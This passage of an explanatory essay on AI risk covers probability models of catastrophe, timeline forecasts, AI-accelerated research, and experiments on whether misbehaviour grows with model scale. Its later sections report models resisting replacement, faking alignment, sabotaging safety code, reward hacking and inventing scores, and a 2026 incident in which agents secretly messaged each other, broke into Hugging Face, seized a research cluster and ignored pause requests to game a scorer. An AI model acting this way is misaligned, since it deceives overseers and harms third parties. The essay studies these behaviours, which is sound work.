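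The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern among real people when it compared a group sceptical about AI risk with a concerned group in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*. The groups disagreed less when they considered longer periods. Progress in many AI capabilities also didn't seem to be a strong crux, a question whose answer would change people's minds. The most informative questions tended to be about alignment for the concerned group, and about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power for the sceptics. Answers to those questions could change the risk whether or not scaling is enough.

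The short-term figure still matters to anyone making decisions now. If only scaling could produce AGI before 2035, ruling it out would remove all the risk from AGI until then, and a government could reasonably use those years differently.

### Ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider how humanity might survive a much longer period, the next few thousand years. They define failure to survive as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom.

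"AI Survival Stories" describes four ways humanity could survive. The science may prove too hard, so that AI never becomes extremely powerful (a technical plateau). Humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau). Powerful AI may have goals that keep it from destroying us (alignment), or people may be able to detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy us (oversight). The risk is the chance that all four of these survival stories fail. The paper calculates it by multiplying the chance that each story fails, given that the ones before it have failed.

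They try this with several imaginary characters:

| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

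(There is also a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5 and 25 per cent. They put this character's risk between about 24 and 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be 32.)

Cappelen and colleagues don't give their own probability for a technical plateau, but they reject the strong optimist's numbers, including the 90 per cent for that plateau, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". In another example, they allow an 80 per cent chance that one of the two plateaus saves us. Even then, anyone who puts the risk below 5 per cent must be at least 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will work if neither plateau does.

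A technical plateau requires much more than the failure of scaling. It requires that nobody can ever build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, by any method, even over thousands of years, and this includes AI that a terrorist group could use to do it. Cappelen and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as a defender of a technical plateau who argues that planning can't come from scaling. On that view AGI needs a fundamentally new architecture, which somebody might still design. Cappelen and colleagues reply that worries about scaling, and about running out of human text to train on, may bear more on the next few decades than on the next few millennia.

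A plateau at human level wouldn't count as safe either, since they too think that enough human-level systems could be dangerous without superintelligence.

If the alignment fan reads a good argument against scaling and raises the chance of a technical plateau from 10 to 30 per cent, the risk falls from 21.6 to 16.8 per cent. The moderate optimist would have to be 92 per cent sure of a technical plateau to get the risk down to 1 per cent. It isn't especially strange to be that sure that language models will plateau, but a technical plateau has to cover every method that anyone will try in the next few thousand years. To be that sure about all of them, the moderate optimist would need a reason why machines can't do what brains do, and an argument about language models doesn't provide one.

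### Problems with multiplying

Multiplying probabilities works even when the premises depend on one another, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. In practice, it is hard to estimate a probability as if the earlier premises were already known to be true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each of three premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true if it is hard and 20 per cent if it is easy. Taken separately, each premise has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. The right answer is 26 per cent, because learning that the first premise is true makes it more likely that alignment is hard, and therefore that the others are true too.

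Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also give a low estimate whatever the subject, because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Six steps at 80 per cent each come to only 26 per cent. In a discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI suspected this error, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He objected that a 5 per cent risk implies 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed to him far too high.

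Carlsmith had already included a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also comes to about 5 per cent. This is weak reassurance, because he was used to the six-premise version and chose the numbers to be consistent with it. His better reply to Bensinger is that refusing to split a claim into steps can hide how many things have to happen before it comes true. A participant in the same discussion who knew about geopolitical forecasting added that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that splitting them into steps usually corrects the estimate downwards.

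Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith doubted that cases like this made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, the 5 per cent estimate would become 10 per cent.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith should ask how we might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how we might avoid catastrophe. Nate Soares likewise thought that, instead of listing things that must all happen for disaster, one could as naturally list ways for disaster to happen. If lasting safety required four achievements, for example, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, we would have only a 41 per cent chance of reaching it. If language models stall and AGI is delayed,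 so that nobody builds a dangerous system until 2071, Carlsmith's calculation counts the delay as a success, even though it has not yet made anyone safer.

Most of these problems affect the total risk more than the share of it that depends on scaling. Lowering the probability of the first premise from 65 to 30 per cent removes 54 per cent of the risk, whether the probabilities of the other premises multiply to 8 per cent or 40 per cent. That percentage would change if the date when AI arrives affects how dangerous it is.

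### If people use the extra time

The date a system arrives probably affects how risky it is. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40 per cent partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems want, and a sceptic about scaling expects to have longer. The table of dates above does not account for this, because it uses the same 7.9 per cent for a system that arrives in 2030 and one that arrives in 2300.

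Suppose instead that the danger starts at 7.9 per cent in 2021 and halves for every fifty years that APS systems take to arrive. If *c* is the starting danger, *h* is the yearly rate at which the systems become possible and *k* is the rate at which the danger declines, the total risk with no deadline is:

$$R = c\,\frac{h}{h+k}$$

If the danger halves every fifty years, *k* is about 0.014. The risk over all time is then 4.8 per cent for someone who started with 65 per cent by 2070, and 2.7 per cent for someone who started with 30 per cent. This difference no longer disappears over longer periods, so on this assumption the failure of scaling would permanently remove some of the risk. If the danger doesn't decline, *k* is zero and both risks are again 7.9 per cent.

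Nobody has measured *k*. It could even be negative if cheap computers accumulate while researchers look for the missing algorithm. It also depends on what people do after language models disappoint them. If governments and funders decide there was never anything to worry about, the extra decades may pass without much safety research.

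## Timeline forecasts and measured progress

If scaling fails, how much extra time we should expect depends on how forecasters arrive at their dates. Some calculate when a developer will be able to afford enough compute to produce AGI, or AI with a similar effect on the world, using existing methods. Others measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend without assuming a particular cause.

### The biological anchors model

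The most influential compute-based forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She asked when somebody could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were running.

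She first estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. She started with the brain because it was the only working example of general intelligence. Each connection between neurons fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten arithmetic operations, which gives about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole brain. She guessed that the model would need about ten times that, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

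The training compute also depends on how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model was an improvement. A model that predicts the next word gets its answer immediately, but one that runs a company might wait years. Cotra didn't know which was closer to the truth, so she spread her bets. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights in a summary of her report:

| What training the model might resemble | Operations needed | Weight |
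|---|---|---|
| One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Training a brain-like network with feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Training a brain-like network with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Training a brain-like network with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
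| All the brain activity in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Something much larger than any of these | No figure | 10% |

(Cotra set the first figure far above the brain's own total of about 10²⁴, partly because a low one implied that the biggest training runs of the time might already have produced transformative AI.)

Cotra's second step was to estimate when anyone could afford this much computation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two or three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's richest country. Together, the two steps gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052,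 which she rounded to 2050.

The assumption that existing methods suffice enters in the first step, where Cotra gave a 90 per cent chance that one of her anchors was roughly right, meaning that some definite amount of compute would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. If a sceptic put that chance at only 30 per cent, and saw no chance of transformative AI by 2050 otherwise, the overall probability of transformative AI by 2050 would fall from 47 to about 16 per cent.

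But that 16 per cent leaves out every way of building transformative AI other than training one huge model. Cotra told Filan that some hand-written code and a collection of specialized models might do it sooner. According to Epoch AI, she also thought her model underestimated the chances of transformative AI by later dates, since researchers would probably have found routes by then that didn't involve scaling up 2020 methods.

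A reader of the post *Draft report on AI timelines* replied that sceptics could also use Cotra's model by entering a much larger compute requirement. They could, but the answer would then be mostly their own guess. Cotra's own estimate of the compute needed was already very wide, spanning about 22 orders of magnitude.

### What the model got wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with what happened between 2020 and 2025. Cotra was close on spending and prices but underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become 30 per cent more efficient each year, but they became about 200 per cent more efficient, so each year a given amount of compute could do what had taken three times as much the year before. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, adjusted its figure downwards, and acknowledged that she had spent less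 time on this input than on any other.

Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, so in 2020 the most heavily weighted anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ operations, was 11.5 factors of ten away. Closing that gap takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. Another forecaster put the new rates into Tom Davidson's extended version of the model and got a date of about 2030.

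Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as much as Cotra had expected from compute and algorithms together. If compute had stayed flat while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same 11.5 factors of ten would have taken 24 years. That estimate probably overstates what algorithms could have done alone, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Still, almost half of the growth, counted in factors of ten, came from better training methods, which many people who doubt "scaling" would call research.

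The new date of 2030 still relies on the old assumption about how much compute is enough. Faster-than-expected growth in compute is not evidence about whether 3 × 10³⁴ operations will produce an AI that can do research or only a very good chatbot.

Yudkowsky had criticized the model for a different reason. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would invent better ones first, so AI would arrive sooner whether or not deep learning paid off quickly. Astral Codex Ten concludes that deep learning did pay off quickly, but this seems premature because nobody has built AGI.

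### Forecasts that extend a trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the question of how much compute is enough by measuring what models can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *T* is how long the task takes a person, *β* is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *β* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. It fails half of four-hour tasks, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work reliably.

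In its January update, METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has been faster since 2024, at about tenfold a year compared with threefold before, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

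The AI Futures team has guessed that AI could begin seriously improving itself once its horizon is somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. METR credited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it evaluated in March 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Extending the trend from there gives these dates:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
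| Three working weeks (120 hours) | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Three working months (500 hours) | Late 2027 | Early 2029 |

The calculation doesn't include compute, model size or any particular kind of network. It would give the same dates if the progress came from new algorithms or from a method that replaced language models. So it doesn't assume the scaling hypothesis, though it does assume that whatever has been raising the horizon will keep doing so. If the cause is growth in spending, for example, the trend will slow when spending can no longer keep growing.

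Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, uses the American space programme to warn against extrapolating trends. Its budget grew about fortyfold in seven years, and anyone extending that trend in the 1960s might have expected a moon base, but the funding then fell. Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, thought language models might beat experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways. He suspected there was a limit but said he had "no earthly idea" what it would be.

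### Where the measurements stand

METR can no longer measure the time horizons of the best models with much confidence. In 2026 its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few tasks of that length. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations that METR had designed to address this problem. They include much longer tasks and some with no clear right answer.

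Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, states that some abilities were still improving exponentially, particularly on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research, so a forecast that extends the coding trend to an automated researcher may be too early.

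Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of task length is equally hard. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length made almost no difference to difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring progress by task length. Beyond 30 minutes the usual scale works fairly well, so this problem explains less of the most recent gains.

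In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes the more basic objection that benchmarks favour neat tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, while real work is messy. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's chart or *AI 2027* suggests. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the chart or *AI 2027* had implied.

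The slower growth matters more than the lower level. If real horizons were a tenth as long as measured ones but doubled just as fast, the dates in the table would move back by only 13 months at the faster doubling rate and 23 at the slower. If real horizons are barely growing, the table's dates are useless. But Naam's evidence covers only a few months, and people may give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. He is right that forecasters should use this kind of data now that companies are releasing it.

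Progress looks steadier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best public score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had measured since 2024, so public models had kept to their trend without clearly exceeding it.

### What caused the gains

In early 2025, simply making models bigger no longer seemed to improve them much. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, an expensive model that Carlini considered only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. GPT-5, released that August, was a better model than GPT-4.5, even though Epoch later estimated that it had probably used less training compute, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training.

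Reinforcement learning drove much of the progress in coding and maths, and it still had room to grow. A developer that spends 1 per cent of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that fiftyfold, to 50 per cent, without buying more chips, but it can do so only once. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning already takes up a large share of training compute.

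The philosopher Toby Ord gave another reason to expect a slowdown. He estimated in late 2025, from charts published by OpenAI, that developers needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much compute while it answered. But letting a model think longer raises the price the user pays for every question.

Long reasoning doesn't account for all the progress, however. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model when it had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Its horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same forecasters had earlier expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because the model nearly maxed out the test. Still, the trained network itself had improved a lot, though the result doesn't separate the effects of better pre-training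 from those of better post-training.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in late 2025 that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He didn't think that making everything a hundred times bigger would transform what AI could do. Yet he expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, so quoting only his doubts about scaling makes his view sound much more reassuring than he intended.

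Progress can continue while one kind of scaling slows, as it did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Evidence that pre-training on more text has stopped helping would remove one reason to expect AGI soon. Removing the urgency would also require showing that reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better algorithms will stop producing gains, and that nothing will replace them in time. That could happen, since each has limits and several could reach them in the same few years if investors lost patience.

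### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The forecasts with the earliest dates rely on AI helping to build better AI. The best evidence that this has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unpublished data and interviews with staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

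This doesn't quite contradict the steady public trend, because METR also counted models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up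 the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

Compute may also deserve more of the credit than METR gave it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers who have more ideas need more computers to test them on. He uses a formula in which progress depends on research labour *L*, whether human or AI, and on the compute *K* available for experiments:

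$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

To make progress 1.9 times as fast, labour would have to rise 3.2-fold if compute stayed fixed, but only 1.9-fold if the company increased compute in proportion. In that case, by Tadepalli's account, AI explains less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80 per cent. The added compute is used for experiments rather than the final training run, so "scaling" could also mean increasing experimental compute.

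The formula can also be used to check employees' estimates of their own productivity. Those using Anthropic's best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. By the formula, that much extra labour would make progress nearly four times as fast, even with no new computers. Some of the gap between this and measured progress may be because the model was new, but people probably also overestimate how much their own faster work speeds up the whole company.

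At a constant 1.9 times the old pace, ten years of progress takes a little over five, but that isn't an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each better model to speed up research by more than the remaining problems get harder. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop this, though the relevant analysis is redacted. Naam's data from OpenAI suggest that AI is still much less useful on real research tasks than on benchmarks. One year of acceleration at one company is too little evidence to tell whether an explosion will follow.

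In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. If so, they crossed it while people still disagreed about how to measure it.

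### The slower forecasts

Many forecasters who have seen this progress still expect AGI to take decades. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts when AI would outperform a professional in the top 10% at every mainly non-physical job. The median answer was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. Skilled generalist forecasters said 2047.

This definition is demanding, because a single profession that AI can't yet master is enough to delay the date, and an AI could be dangerous without being a good lawyer. The institute has also found that its median expert tends to underestimate progress on benchmarks. But if METR's results on judgement hold up, the definition may capture slow progress that benchmarks miss, since scores could keep rising for years while AI still lacked the last few abilities it needed.

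The condition also matters, because the panel's median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent. In 2020, when GPT-3 was the best language model, Cotra's model gave a 47 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2050.

Cotra told Filan that if there had been no plausible route to transformative AI for 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have talked less about AI and done more work that takes a generation to show results, such as working with high-school students. Given a chance of tens of per cent within 10 to 20 years, she said, it made sense to fund work on the particular companies and kinds of model likely to be involved. A forecast with a median of 2050 can justify some of both, because it still allows for AGI in the 2030s.

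## Experiments and incidents: whether dangerous behaviour comes with scale

Whether AGI would be dangerous is a separate question from when it will arrive. To investigate the danger, researchers test whether today's models already behave in the ways predicted in arguments for catastrophe, such as deceiving their supervisors or resisting shutdown, and whether bigger models do so more.

If misbehaviour grows with the size of the model, an end to scaling would also limit the danger. If it comes from reinforcement learning or from training on bad examples, developers can produce it without building bigger models. Or models may have misbehaved in much the same way for years, and the behaviour only becomes harmful once they are skilled enough. In that case any gain in ability increases the danger, whether it comes from scale or from a new idea. There is some evidence for each of these possibilities.

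### What changes as models get bigger

Early evidence suggested that dangerous behaviour increases with model size. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write many test questions, then put the questions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models more often gave answers that favoured gaining resources and preserving their own goals. More training on human ratings also made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down.

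But these results are about what models write, and a model that imitates people better will also be better at writing that it doesn't want to die. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, had 23 leading models decide whether a new AI system should replace an old one, rather than asking them about their wishes. They kept the facts the same but told the model sometimes that it was the old system and sometimes that it was the new one. Most of the models gave answers that depended on their role rather than the facts more than 40 per cent of the time, for example by inventing costs of switching when they faced replacement. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, though the models were still only giving advice about an imaginary upgrade.

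The largest comparison of model sizes concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world in response to unrelated questions.

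In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Given an opening about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

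Only two of the 12 open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation.

That leaves a lot unexplained. Compared with secure code, insecure code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score by an average of 3.7 points, but it lowered the score of the base version, which has the same number of parameters, by only 1.8. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters lost an average of 1.5 points, more than the 1.1 lost by the Qwen model with 235 billion, though the drop was statistically significant in only one of Llama's two runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that behaved better at the start tended to get worse by more, even after controlling for size.

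Studies of other kinds of misbehaviour disagree about whether it rises or falls with scale. Some concern reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, as Byrnes's Tetris player did. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a training environment in which a model with 7 billion parameters cheated 48 per cent of the time and one with 14 billion cheated 65 per cent of the time. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when Qwen models were trained repeatedly on their own outputs, willingness to comply with harmful requests rose more in the larger models. This is partly because the smaller ones had been more willing to begin with.

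In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, cheating fell as models grew from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, though the largest still cheated 11.9 per cent of the time under the better of two reward schemes. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how coding agents do on tests they can see and on tests they can't. The gap was smaller for more capable agents, but never zero. A weak agent may fail the hidden tests because it can't build the program properly, which isn't quite the same as cheating.

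*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for being consistent with itself had opposite effects on reward hacking at different model sizes. The training reduced reward hacking in 58 per cent of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters, no runs showed a reduction, and reward hacking rose by an average of 23 per cent. Results for emergent misalignment, however, improved at the larger size.

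So dangerous behaviour has no general scaling law like the one for prediction error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, also warns against inferring one by comparing cheating rates across models, because the models differ in training as well as size and were given different prompts and tasks.

### What training does to a model of a given size

Emergent misalignment can occur in a small model if the bad examples are suitable. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in a model with half a billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.1. They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports instead of insecure code.

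Schreiber and Goldstein got a similar result when they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, though the effect was again stronger in bigger models, with a correlation of 0.90. They also cite work by Chua and colleagues on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice. Researchers found no emergent misalignment in the same model after training on insecure code, so size can't explain the difference.

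Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment "an avoidable training artifact", because a model usually learns its task before it becomes misaligned. In 71 per cent of the insecure-code cases, they could have stopped training before the misalignment appeared and still kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. With medical advice, stopping early never achieved this for the broad measure of misalignment. A developer also has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

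Companies use a lot of reinforcement learning to train their products. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to pretend to be aligned and to cooperate with malicious users. When it worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so.

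Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the other bad behaviour, even though the model went on cheating. So developers may be able to keep cheating from leading to broader misalignment. The experiment also doesn't show how often a model would learn to cheat if researchers hadn't told it how.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, came closer to separating the effect of reinforcement learning from that of size. He gave 13 models computer tasks, such as searching logs or training a small model, that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, came from the same base network of 671 billion parameters. V3, whose later training relied mostly on examples, cheated 0.6 per cent of the time, while R1-Zero, whose later training relied on reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9 per cent of the time. When asked to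 train a model and measure its accuracy, R1-Zero once submitted an empty file with invented scores.

The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment. Nor does reinforcement learning always have this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had some of it, along with other safety training, and never cheated on the standard tasks. Still, the result fits Byrnes's worry that rewarding success weakens good behaviour. It also matters for anyone who is reassured by the prospect of networks no longer getting bigger, because companies can keep adding reinforcement learning to a network that has stopped growing.

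### Longer and harder tasks

Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks, which took more honest work but offered the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models cheated more often on them. These are five of the results:

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
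| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

(The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself.)

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the same pattern for five newer models in most of its games. When a model could remember earlier games, it tended to keep cheating once it had started. People give more capable models harder jobs, so a new model could cheat less than the old one on every task and still cheat as often in practice.

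Harder tasks also produce more random mistakes, which could make AI less dangerous. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. A model that picks the same wrong answer on every attempt has a high bias, and one that keeps changing its answer has a high variance. They measured the share of the error that was random:

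$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a range of Qwen models on science questions, programming tasks and some of the safety questions from Perez and colleagues. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger Qwen models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more coherent, and possibly less, on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, AI is less likely to gain decisive power, a step in the case for catastrophe, because doing so presumably takes a long and consistent effort.

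But incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 for each. Incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, although the large model has half the random error and a sixth of the consistent error.

Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers. They expect that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error will come to outweigh random error as models get more capable. They found that averaging several attempts removed much of the randomness. Averaging is hard with real-world actions, because many can't be undone, but agents that check and build on each other's work might get some of the same benefit.

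### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

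The agents did all this to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93 per cent came from those 198. Many agents had already worked out the answer they needed to submit but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

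A jump in size doesn't seem to have caused this. The model that did most of the damage was an internal one "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol", another OpenAI model in the same tests. OpenAI puts more emphasis on training. Elaborate cheating and unauthorized communication both became more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the model. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

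Ability mattered too. OpenAI compares the incident to a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled, collecting the same targets repeatedly. That program also found a way to score without doing its job, but it lacked the ability to break into another company.

Separating these causes would take more experiments. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read much of the material.

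The swarm was far from fully coordinated, since agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. But one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, others divided up the work, and together they reached results that none could have reached alone. Hundreds of error-prone agents spent days pursuing the same wrong aim, which is roughly the exception that Hägele and colleagues allowed for.

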